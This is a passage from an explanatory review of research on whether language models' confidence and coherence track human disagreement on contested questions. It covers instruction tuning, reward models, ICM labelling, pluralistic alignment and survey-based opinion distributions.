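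Later work also found newer models decisive, and compared their answers with people's. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Takemoto using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large international survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models mostly shared the public's preferences but chose the preferred option almost every time, while people's answers were more mixed. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models choosing between patients can appear to agree with people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones.

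*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) directly compares hesitation in people and language models, using a measure called boundary mass. People scored 0.6, while GPT models and the Claude 4.5 series scored 0.2 or less, even where their preferences differed from the human consensus. Claude 3 Haiku, an older assistant, scored 0.5. An assistant can therefore remain almost as hesitant as people after post-training, though most of the strong ones in this comparison did not.

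Models also give a narrower range of reasons than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared human and model judgements on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values mentioned in models' explanations, compared with 35.2% in people's. Several samples that cite the same value may look like independent support for a verdict when the model has only repeated one line of thought.

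### How closely uncertainty follows disagreement

Comparing clear scenarios with ambiguous ones shows only whether a model detects a large difference. To decide which questions to leave out of training, a developer would need the model's uncertainty to rise and fall with human disagreement across many questions. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They used 15 pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which was post-trained to follow requests. They measured human disagreement by the entropy of people's answers and compared it with various measures of the model's uncertainty.

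The correlation was weak to moderate on multiple-choice questions of general knowledge. It was consistently detectable but very weak on ProtoQA, a set of opinion questions in the style of a television quiz. Its questions, such as what might protect you from the sun at the beach, test everyday associations more than moral views. When the models answered general-knowledge questions in their own words, there was almost no correlation. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

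An earlier study, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), also used multiple-choice questions and reported especially strong correlations for a few measures, including entropy over the answer options. The weaker results from a wider range of models and tasks suggest that these correlations don't hold reliably, particularly outside multiple-choice questions.

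Moore and colleagues also fitted a linear formula that predicted human disagreement from the model's internal activations. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation was about 0.6, compared with at most 0.32 for any measure based on its output probabilities. As with the labelled probe in Canavan and colleagues' experiment, the model contained more information than its output showed. But extracting it required human data, which confidence training is meant to avoid.

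### What instruction tuning does to the link

In Moore and colleagues' comparison, instruction tuning weakened the link between human disagreement and nearly every measure of model uncertainty on general-knowledge questions. It also made many measures of confidence less well calibrated.

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of instruction tuning depends on how divided people are. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. Models predicted what share of a population gave each answer, scoring 100 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than a guess of equal shares. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reaching zero when the entropy of the human answers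 was about 80% of its maximum. Beyond that point, tuning made the predictions worse.

With two options, a split of roughly 76 to 24 has 80% of the maximum entropy. The question about cars has a 60–40 split, so its entropy is well above that level.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the different goals of the two training stages. Pretraining pushes a model to cover the many views in its training text, while preference training rewards it for concentrating on responses that score well, even if this leaves out other valid ones. In their statistical analysis, tuning adds 6.46 points, probably because the model follows instructions better, and takes away 1.74 points because its answers are less varied.

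Some of the difference between base and tuned models may come from how Hu and colleagues collected the answers. They took base models' answers from token probabilities but asked tuned models to state percentages, because each kind of model does better that way. The task was also to predict a population's views, which a model could do accurately while being certain of its own.

### Reward models and judges

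Preference training itself depends on reward models, and these often miss disagreement too. In the standard approach, the gap between the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two responses determines the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is therefore a form of confidence about people's preferences, and it should be smaller when people are divided.

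*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses identified the pairs that strongly divided annotators. It used two datasets in which several annotators compared the same responses. Every standard reward model had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on each annotator's label instead of the majority label made little difference. Reward models that predicted a spread of scores for each response did better, and the versions developed in the paper had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.65.

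Language models acting as judges had a similar problem. On one dataset, a judge picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and in 76% of the pairs on which they strongly disagreed. A model that grades its own answers during training could likewise pick a clear winner on questions that divide people.

More than three-quarters of these disagreements involved factors that have little to do with values, such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Refusals are closer to a value-laden task, because annotators disagreed about whether the model should help at all. When annotators were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge preferred the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

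### Reasoning training and annotator disagreement

Reasoning training usually rewards a model for reaching a single verifiable answer. Ni and colleagues asked whether this makes it worse at recognising that a question has several defensible answers. They compared DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models with preference-trained models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The tasks were classifying emotions in posts, judging whether a chatbot's reply was helpful, and detecting hate speech, which is the closest of the three to a contested moral judgement.

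The models had to predict what share of annotators would give a label. On randomly chosen items, where people mostly agreed, the reasoning models' predictions were closer than those of the preference-trained models in 62% of comparisons. But on items where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models were closer in only 18% of matched comparisons.

Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. In 70% of comparisons, preference-trained models predicted divided opinions better when they reasoned first than when they answered directly. The result for reasoning training is also less clear when measured by average error. Without worked examples in the prompt, the reasoning models had larger average errors than preference-trained models that reasoned first on all five sets of divided items, but smaller errors than those that answered directly on four of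 the five.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and its preference-trained counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model took account of people's different backgrounds. Longer reasoning rarely produced a significant improvement. Hu and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from extra reasoning either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on their benchmark fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5, when it was allowed to reason.

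The way a model expressed its prediction mattered more. Ni and colleagues either asked the model what share of annotators would choose each label, or sampled its answer ten times and counted the labels. On divided items, the stated shares were closer to the annotators' actual split in 98% of comparisons. When sampling, they asked for the most likely label, so a model that correctly expected a 60–40 split could have given the same label all ten times. A majority-vote reward relies on the same kind of count, so even the full vote shares may be a poor measure of how divided people are.

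Asking for a percentage also has limits. On four of the five sets of items people disagreed on, a small model that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on human labels beat all the large models.

### When confidence can flag a contested question

Confidence is most useful for ranking multiple-choice questions by how contested they are, using a base model's probabilities over the options. Even then, the highest correlation with human disagreement among Gemma 2 9B's output measures was 0.32, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, and that figure comes from factual questions. A developer could use the ranking to choose questions for people to review, but not to estimate what share of the public holds each view.

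In an instruction-tuned assistant, high confidence is weak evidence that people agree, because many assistants answer confidently on dilemmas that divide people. Low confidence is slightly better evidence that people disagree, but it can also come from confusing wording or missing knowledge. Asking the assistant to predict how opinion splits seems better than counting how often it gives each answer itself. The prediction can still be wrong, but it can be checked against surveys.

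None of these studies measured the link before and after training on confidence, but the formula for sharpening suggests that training would make contested questions harder to distinguish by confidence. The three full steps that took a model from 60% to 97% on a contested question would also take it from 90% to 99.4% on one where people mostly agree. Confidence would still be lower on the contested question, but the gap would shrink from 30 points to less than three. In a vote among 64 samples, about two answers would dissent on the contested question and usually none on the other. A developer who wanted to keep contested questions out of the training set would therefore have to measure confidence before training starts.

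## Can agreement among a model's own judgements replace confidence?

A developer who distrusts a model's confidence in single answers could instead measure how well a set of answers fits together. Someone who wants to close the city centre to cars will probably also want higher parking fees, so their answer to one question is evidence about their answer to the other. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a labelling method by Wen and colleagues, applies this idea. It uses no human labels and searches for the set of labels that are most predictable from one another under a base model.

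Coherence is still a confidence signal, but it scores an answer by how well it fits the model's other answers. An answer that fits poorly with the others can therefore be rejected even if the model was sure of it.

### How ICM chooses labels

Each item is a claim that the model labels True or False. ICM gives a labelled set $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

$P(D)$ is mutual predictability, the sum of log probabilities defined earlier. $I(D)$ is the penalty for contradictions, the number of label pairs that break a simple logical rule. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two, and Wen and colleagues start with 50.

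A made-up example with three questions shows what mutual predictability favours. Suppose a base model has learned that a city has two equally common kinds of resident. Greens usually want to close the centre to cars, raise parking fees and leave the ring road as it is, while Drivers usually want the opposite on all three. Each resident gives their group's usual answer to each question 90% of the time. The table shows the probability the model assigns to each label after seeing the other two.

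| Close the centre? | Raise parking fees? | Widen the ring road? | Probability of each label | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 | −0.35 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 | −0.35 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.50, 0.11, 0.50 | −3.60 |

The mixed set scores poorly, but the sets for the two opposite outlooks tie. Naming a group in the prompt can break the tie. If the prompt mentions an environmental group and the model assigns a 95% probability to a green resident, the green set scores −0.32 and the driver set −0.87. With ten such questions, however, the two scores would again be nearly equal, because nine driver-like answers outweigh the hint about the group. The result would then depend on where the search starts.

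A thousand claims have too many possible combinations of labels to check, so ICM uses a version of simulated annealing, a search that accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck. ICM usually starts by giving random labels to eight claims. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the current labels, repairs any contradictions and recomputes the score. If the score rises, ICM keeps the change. If the score falls, ICM keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in score and $T$ is the search temperature, which falls over time.

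Suppose a new label has a probability of 0.9 and doesn't affect the others. With $\alpha = 50$, it lowers the score by about 5.3. ICM would keep it 59% of the time at the first step, when $T$ is 10, but only 2% of the time at step 1,000, when $T$ is about 1.3. Wen and colleagues reduce $\alpha$ to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

The repair step matters because the score is barely lowered by contradictions. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so at $\alpha = 50$ each pair lowers the score as much as a drop of 0.04 in the sum of logarithms. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions.

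The ICM paper's illustration has four claims. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The other two make the same opposing claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. ICM should favour honesty and correct code. Labels that favoured lying and cheating would follow the same logical rule and also fit each other, so ICM should reject them only because the base model already associates honesty and correct code with harmlessness.

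### Truth, mathematics and helpfulness

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 base models on ICM's labels for three tasks. On TruthfulQA, the model judges answers to questions about common misconceptions. On GSM8K, it judges solutions to school mathematics problems. On Alpaca, it decides which of two replies is more helpful and harmless.

| Task | Accuracy after training on ICM labels | Accuracy after training on reference labels |
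|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

Alpaca is the closest of these to a value-laden task. Its human training labels came from one person per pair, while the test used the majority view of four people. ICM therefore beat single annotators at predicting a majority, but this doesn't show that it captured how much people disagreed.

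Wen and colleagues also used a faster variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave this assistant about the same average score as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

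ICM failed when the target was an arbitrary preference. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better, and ICM did no better than guessing. They conclude that ICM can only draw out concepts that are already salient to the model. It could fail in the same way on the values of a group that the pretraining text rarely describes.

### A cheaper way to get similar labels

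Later work suggests that the elaborate search may be unnecessary. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested bootstrapping, which uses a model's earlier labels as examples in its prompt. Combined with a rule against contradictions, this closed 83–100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with correctly labelled ones. With fine-tuning, it closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap. Even examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap in prompting, probably because they show the model what the task is. High accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence for coherence than it first seems.

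Bootstrapping is also much faster than ICM. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that bootstrapped labels are often about as accurate as ICM's.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's original results, although they confirmed their settings with Wen's team. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished, and a developer without the correct labels would not have known when to stop it.

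They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA test. Its consistency rule requires two answers to the same question to get the same label if the answer key labels them the same. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Once the model recognises that London is wrong, the rule makes it reject the others too. ICM therefore used some information from the answer key to get its TruthfulQA result.

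### Labels for countries, parties and styles

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, applied ICM to steerable pluralism, where a model should answer as a named group (the "persona") would. A base model uses ICM to label a set of claims about a persona, such as the claim that most people in Brazil would say women should have equal rights with men. The instruction-tuned version of the same model then answers new questions for that persona, with the labelled claims in its prompt. Mahbub and colleagues used the base model for labelling because they expected it to preserve more varied values, and the tuned one for answering because it follows instructions better.

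These claims are about values, but surveys can settle most of them. For example, whether most Brazilians hold a particular moral view is a factual question.

Mahbub and colleagues used four datasets:

- GlobalOpinionQA contains international survey questions. They chose 180 that had answers from all 13 countries in the study.
- OpinionQA contains questions from US surveys by the Pew Research Center. The personas were Democrats, Republicans and Independents.
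- Persona-Tailoring contains pairs of chatbot replies. The personas were four tastes in style, such as direct and factual or empathetic and conversational.
- OvertonBench contains open-ended questions on US politics. The model wrote a reply, and another language model rated out of five how well it represented Democrats, Republicans or Independents.

For the surveys, accuracy is how often the model's label for a claim matches the group's most common answer. The comparison condition used the same example claims with correct labels from human data. The results are for Llama-3.1-70B.

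| Dataset | ICM labels in the prompt | Human labels in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench (out of 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

With a persona but no examples, the model scored 63.9% on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5% on OpinionQA. ICM's labels closed the whole gap to human labels on both surveys, even though their accuracy ranged from only 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany.

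ICM also reduced expected calibration error, measured against the most common answer, from 0.195 to 0.155 on GlobalOpinionQA and from 0.206 to 0.167 on OpinionQA. Human labels reduced it to 0.158 and 0.146, respectively. Lower error on this measure doesn't show that the model better matches the spread of opinion. Mahbub and colleagues say they also compare predicted and observed distributions of opinion, but the chart they cite shows only accuracy.

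The experiments put the labels in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. Wen and colleagues did train weights on ICM's labels, but for truthfulness, mathematics and general helpfulness. These experiments therefore don't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on its own coherent account of a group's values, then used the new model to produce the next set of labels.

### Equally accurate labels that fit together less well

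To test whether coherence itself helped, Mahbub and colleagues changed ICM's labels at random until they had a less coherent set with accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. They averaged the results over five such sets. If only accuracy mattered, these labels should have worked as well as ICM's when used as examples.

The control did worse than ICM on all four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues report a difference of roughly eight points on each survey and say that the control did no better than using no examples on GlobalOpinionQA. Their detailed results for that dataset show a smaller difference, with ICM at 71.7%, the control at 67.0% and no examples at 63.9%. ICM's lead over the control ranged from zero to 8.5 points across the four parts of the dataset, which they tested separately.

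The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Mahbub and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, and ICM beat the control in 23 of 24 model-dataset combinations. Wen and colleagues had found the same pattern on their own tasks.

Another possible explanation for the control's weakness is that random changes can put a wrong label on an easy claim, such as one about equal rights for women, and so give a badly misleading picture of a country. ICM's mistakes are probably on claims that are difficult for the model, where a wrong example may do less damage. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels work better because they match the model's understanding of the task. A fairer control would make mistakes on claims as difficult as those ICM gets wrong.

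### Groups and models that gained nothing

The averages combine very different results for different groups. Accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, but it was not significantly better than with no examples for Nigeria and Russia, and it fell for Brazil. On OpinionQA, accuracy rose for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. This fits the idea that coherence helps most when one answer predicts another, since it is harder to predict which views go together for Independents.

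On OvertonBench, the group that the model had represented worst gained the most. The score for Republicans rose from 2.80 to 3.88, while the score for Democrats rose from 4.75 to 4.80. ICM can therefore reduce a political imbalance in a model's replies, at least as measured by a language model's ratings.

On GlobalOpinionQA, only Llama-3.1-70B fully matched the gain from human labels. The smaller models achieved roughly half to two-thirds of it. The smallest OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of the four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough knowledge of a group's values before ICM can bring it out.

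### Four human labels for each country

Where that knowledge is limited, a few human answers might help. Mahbub and colleagues tested this for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. They ran ICM, replaced the label that was hardest for the model to predict from the others with the human answer, and ran ICM again with that answer fixed. They did this once in each of four parts of the data, giving four human labels per country. They took the human answers from the existing survey, so the test only simulated collecting new ones.

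Asking about the least certain labels worked better than asking four randomly chosen questions in all three countries. Nigeria's test accuracy rose by about 33 points to 70%, compared with 42% using random questions. Britain reached 76%, compared with 61%, and Indonesia reached 61%, compared with 54%.

This is a promising use of a confidence signal, because it directs human effort without deciding the answer. But the evidence is thin. Mahbub and colleagues say in one place that they chose these countries for their low scores, and in another that they reported the countries with significant differences. Either choice makes a large improvement more likely to appear by chance. They also used one fixed random seed. A 33-point gain to 70% implies a baseline of 37%, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the baseline as roughly even.

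The results for Nigeria suggest that separate runs can differ a lot. In the main experiment, which used no human answers, 77% of ICM's labels for Nigeria were correct, but only 61% were correct when ICM was given four human answers chosen by a different measure of uncertainty. Correct answers shouldn't normally make the other labels worse, so some of the 33-point gain may also be due to chance.

When the human answers were added, the label sets for all three countries became less coherent, but test accuracy improved. For example, the model's original labels for Nigeria were more coherent than the later ones but matched Nigerians' answers less closely.

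The final results show a similar mismatch between countries, with Indonesia's labels more coherent than Britain's (a score of 150 against 125) but less often correct (75% against 90%). Coherence scores can depend on the number and type of claims, so this comparison is only a rough guide. Within Indonesia, though, labels based on randomly chosen questions were less coherent than those based on uncertain ones (138 against 150) and more often correct (81% against 75%). The more coherent labels still gave better test accuracy, which supports the claim that coherence makes examples more useful, even though it doesn't make them a more accurate record of what Indonesians think.

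### Can a coherent set of values be wrong?

Mahbub and colleagues justify their approach by appealing to reflective equilibrium, an idea the philosopher John Rawls introduced in 1971. A person compares their moral principles with their judgements about particular cases and, where the two conflict, revises either one until they fit. On this view, a value judgement gains support from fitting with the person's other judgements and principles. Mahbub and colleagues argue by analogy that a description of a group's values is valid because its parts are consistent with one another.

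The philosophers Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare objected that this process may only make a person's existing prejudices more consistent. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) sets out a reply based on the "wide" version, which also includes background theories about the world. A strong theory or principle can overturn an intuition, and new experience can lead the person to reconsider their conclusions.

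ICM lacks most of what makes this reply work. It can revise labels, but the model's weights, which hold anything resembling principles or background theories, stay fixed, and the search adds no new experience. If the pretraining text gave the model a consistent prejudice against an ethnic group, labels that express it on every question would predict one another very well. Correcting one label would make the set less coherent, so the search would tend to restore the prejudiced label. Bootstrapping can be equally one-sided. On the mixed mathematics and political claims described earlier, Canavan and colleagues found that it ended up marking every liberal answer as correct.

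The most developed defence of coherence comes from Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. (Shi Feng is an author of this paper as well as those by Wen and Mahbub.) They define coherence as the log probability of a whole set of answers, found by adding one answer at a time:

$$\chi = \log_2 P(y_1) + \log_2 P(y_2 \mid y_1) + \log_2 P(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2) + \dots$$

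ICM's measure predicts every label from all the others. In the earlier example, the environmental group had less and less effect on the score as the number of questions grew. Qiu and colleagues' measure would preserve that effect because it includes how likely the outlook was in the first place. With the same 95% hint, the green set would stay about 19 times as probable as the driver set, no matter how many questions there were.

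Qiu and colleagues prove that, for a particular worst-case guarantee, the best model to use is the one whose probabilities come closest to the process that generated the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is usually the best available choice because it has learned from so much text. A method without new labels therefore gets its information from pretraining, so coherence can only be as good a guide as the pretraining text. The true answers to a survey question are what people said, but nobody can supply the true answers that the theorem requires for a contested moral question.

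Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that the search could settle on beliefs that are coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has learned many facts that contradict conspiracy theories, so those theories score low, and that better reasoning will expose subtler contradictions. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one best set of beliefs.

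One of their experiments supports this reply for mathematics. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of about five related problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the misleading solutions higher probability when it judged each solution separately. But the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another. Qiu and colleagues suggest that misleading arguments fit badly with related work because they have to avoid true statements that would expose them. This is less of a problem for a prejudice, because a moral view can conflict with other people's values without contradicting any fact.

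They give the example of slavery, arguing that defences of it became incoherent once people had the idea of universal human rights. But someone could restore consistency either by rejecting slavery or by denying that enslaved people had those rights. To prefer the first, a person needs some reason beyond consistency, such as evidence about the people concerned or a principle that they refuse to give up. Checking for coherence is useful for finding the conflict between the two beliefs, but a model whose training text favoured the second solution might find that solution more coherent.

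Coherence can also favour a minority preference that is consistent across questions. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of the probability goes to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% is split evenly among the four combinations of two other sauces, at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise is the least common choice for either food, at 30% against 35% for each of the other sauces. Yet mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, because it is more probable than any other combination.

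If the questions were about taxes and immigration, the same arithmetic would favour a bloc whose members agree on every question over a larger group of people who hold many different combinations of views. Mahbub and colleagues used claims about what most people in a group would say, which may limit this effect, but they didn't test for it.

A label that reflects a coherent prejudice is accurate if the developer wants to predict how a group that holds the prejudice will answer a survey. If the developer wants the best-supported moral answer, the label is a mistake, and its consistency with the other labels makes the mistake harder to notice. Nigeria's four survey answers are closer to the new experience that wide reflective equilibrium calls for. They came from outside the model, and they were useful because the model could not predict them.

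## How well do group-level values describe the people in a group?

ICM's country labels record whether most people in a country would agree with a claim. Such a label can be correct even when nearly half the population holds the opposite view. A representation of values is coarse if it gives a single description to people who hold different values. Examples include a prompt that names only a country or party, a dataset that keeps only the majority answer to each question, and a rating scheme that puts every reply on one general scale such as "harmlessness". A model that trained on its own confidence in a coarse description would become more certain of it, but the description would still leave out the values of the same people.

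### What a single label leaves out

Suppose 55% of people in Country A and 90% in Country B would say Yes to closing city centres to cars. If we label each country with its majority answer, both get the label Yes, and a model that always answers Yes gets a perfect score. But that model overstates support by 45 points in Country A and 10 points in Country B.

Now suppose that Country A has two regions with equal populations. In the north 80% of people say Yes, and in the south 30% do. The average is 55%, so the national label is Yes, although 70% of southerners say No. Giving each region its own label would match the views of 75% of the country instead of 55%, but would still misdescribe the other 25%. Regional labels help here because the majority answer differs between the regions. If both regions had split 55 to 45, regional labels would match no more people than the national label does.

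A general scale hides people's reasons as well as their disagreement. Suppose two annotators each give a reply about euthanasia a harmlessness score out of ten. One gives it a 2 because she thinks it treats a life too lightly, and the other gives it an 8 because he values the patient's freedom to choose. The average is 5, the same as if both had found the reply slightly objectionable. In their 2024 proposal on pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues criticise training on human preferences because it fits models to averages like this and treats variation between people as noise.

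### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Much of the research comparing models with public opinion uses OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, the survey datasets Mahbub and colleagues used to test ICM. Both date from 2023 and include the share of people who chose each answer, so researchers can compare a model with the full distribution of answers. GlobalOpinionQA draws partly on the cross-national World Values Survey.

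*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) summarises the first findings from two datasets. Using OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback leaned left compared with US demographic groups and poorly reflected the views of some groups, such as people aged 65 and over. Using GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues found that a model's answers were closer to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries than to opinion elsewhere.

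### The spread of opinion within a country

Ziaei tested whether more recent models reproduce disagreement within a country. Each prompt described one respondent to the World Values Survey in about 60 words, including their age, gender, country, religion, trust in others and broad attitude to tradition. The model then had to predict that person's answer. The test used 10,000 pairs of respondents and questions, covering 12 countries and six questions. For each country and question, Ziaei compared the standard deviation of the model's answers with that of the real ones:

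$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}}{\sigma_{\text{people}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and 0 means it gives everyone in the country the same answer. The ratio can be 1 even if the answers are wrong, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy. The table follows Llama 3.1 70B through the stages of post-training that turned it into an open assistant called Tulu 3. The last two rows show results for simple rules that ignore the individual.

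| Model or rule | Correct answers | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| DPO version, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |
| Most common answer to each question | 52.6% | 0 |
| Most common answer in each country | 63.2% | 0 |

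Supervised fine-tuning removed half the spread and barely improved accuracy. None of the models was as accurate as a rule that gives everyone their country's most common answer. That rule erases all disagreement within each country, and it had the advantage of using the test answers. Without training on the survey, the models in the table did slightly worse than a rule that ignored both the person and the country.

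Training on answers to 15 other survey questions from the same 12 countries made the model more accurate but further reduced the spread of its answers, more for some countries than others. The trained model kept only 11% of the human spread for Nigeria, compared with 70–87% for WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 changed fewer than 4% of its answers. The overall distance between its answers and the human distribution still shrank from 0.69 to 0.55, because the answers were closer to the right part of the scale, but the base model had the smallest distance, 0.52. In a smaller family of models, Qwen 3.5 9B, the gap between WEIRD and other countries was small at every stage, so the result for Nigeria may not be typical.

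Changing the reward did not solve the problem. Ziaei trained the Qwen model with GRPO and a reward designed to match the human distribution. Accuracy rose from 38% to 48%, but the spread ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about training on survey answers. It fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on human responses to three surveys. Before training, three of the four gave too narrow a range of answers on every survey, most severely on the World Values Survey. Different ways of measuring spread may explain part of the disagreement. Ziaei usually recorded only a model's most likely answer and tried random sampling only on models that had learned the survey through DPO. In the version trained by supervised fine-tuning, spread fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and sampling its answers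 might have revealed more spread.

### Answering as a person and predicting a group

A model can represent a group by answering many times as one of its members, or by stating what percentage of the group would choose each answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, using three base models and their post-trained versions. Each prompt named either no group or one of six groups, such as Republicans, Protestants or people with high incomes.

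When answering as a person, the model replied in its own words, and another model matched the reply to one of the survey's options. The table shows the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move to turn the model's distribution into the human one. If the model answers Yes 60% of the time and the public answers Yes 40% of the time, the distance is 0.20.

| Model pair | Answering as a person: base | Answering as a person: post-trained | Stating percentages: base | Stating percentages: post-trained |
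|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were much better at answering as people, while the post-trained versions were usually better at stating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on percentages, scored best at 0.142 (lower is better). Guessing equal shares for every answer would score 0.271, and the base models' sampled answers were hardly better than that. They did better on a measure that accounts for how close a wrong answer is to the right one, beating equal shares in 20 of 21 comparisons.

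Base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models exaggerated them to roughly twice their real size. If two parties were 30 points apart on a question, a base model would typically put them about 21 points apart and a post-trained model about 60. Grief-Albert and colleagues interpret the exaggeration as stereotyping.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also reports that models describe a distribution of answers better than they sample from it. On more than half of the questions in a public-opinion benchmark, an instruction-tuned model given the same persona gave the same answer every time. Asking it once for the whole distribution had less than half the error of combining answers from many personas. The tendency to repeat one answer grew with each stage of post-training.

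A post-trained model's samples may therefore be nearly unanimous even if the model can estimate fairly accurately how the public is divided. It is unknown whether this ability would survive training on a majority vote, but *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) gives some reason for hope. The study trained models on one side's answers to political and religious survey questions, which shifted their default answers to that side and made them harder to steer towards other groups. Further training on recognising groups' views made the models easier to steer than they were before either round of training, though their default answers still favoured the side they were first trained on about 90% of the time.

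### Naming a group in the prompt

Demographic prompting adds a line such as "Imagine you are a woman" to a question. It is easy to do, but it often fails. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested it with 15 models on 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey about science and health. They obtained a distribution of answers from each model by asking for percentages, sampling five answers to the same prompt, or asking the question in five different ways.

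Their score is based on the Wasserstein distance $W$, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale of answers. Mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" therefore costs less than mistaking it for "very unlikely". With $N$ options, the score is

$$100\left(1 - \frac{W}{N-1}\right)$$

On a question with four options, a score of 80 means probability has to move an average of 0.6 steps along the scale. Across the five main models, naming the group raised the score from 80.1 to 81.1 when the models stated percentages and from 64.1 to 66.4 when they answered paraphrased questions. With repeated sampling, the score stayed at 64.0. In many individual settings, naming the group made the match worse.

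Kambhatla and colleagues then used human data to correct the models' output without changing their weights. For each combination of survey, model, prompt type and method of obtaining a distribution, they fitted a regression that predicts the share of people who chose an answer from the share the model gave it. For example, if a model gives "a lot" 60% and 25% of people chose it, that pair of numbers is one training example. For a new question, they converted each answer's share separately and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. They tested the regressions on a tenth of the questions, held out from training. They did not hold out any groups, so the experiment can't show whether a correction works for a group without survey data.

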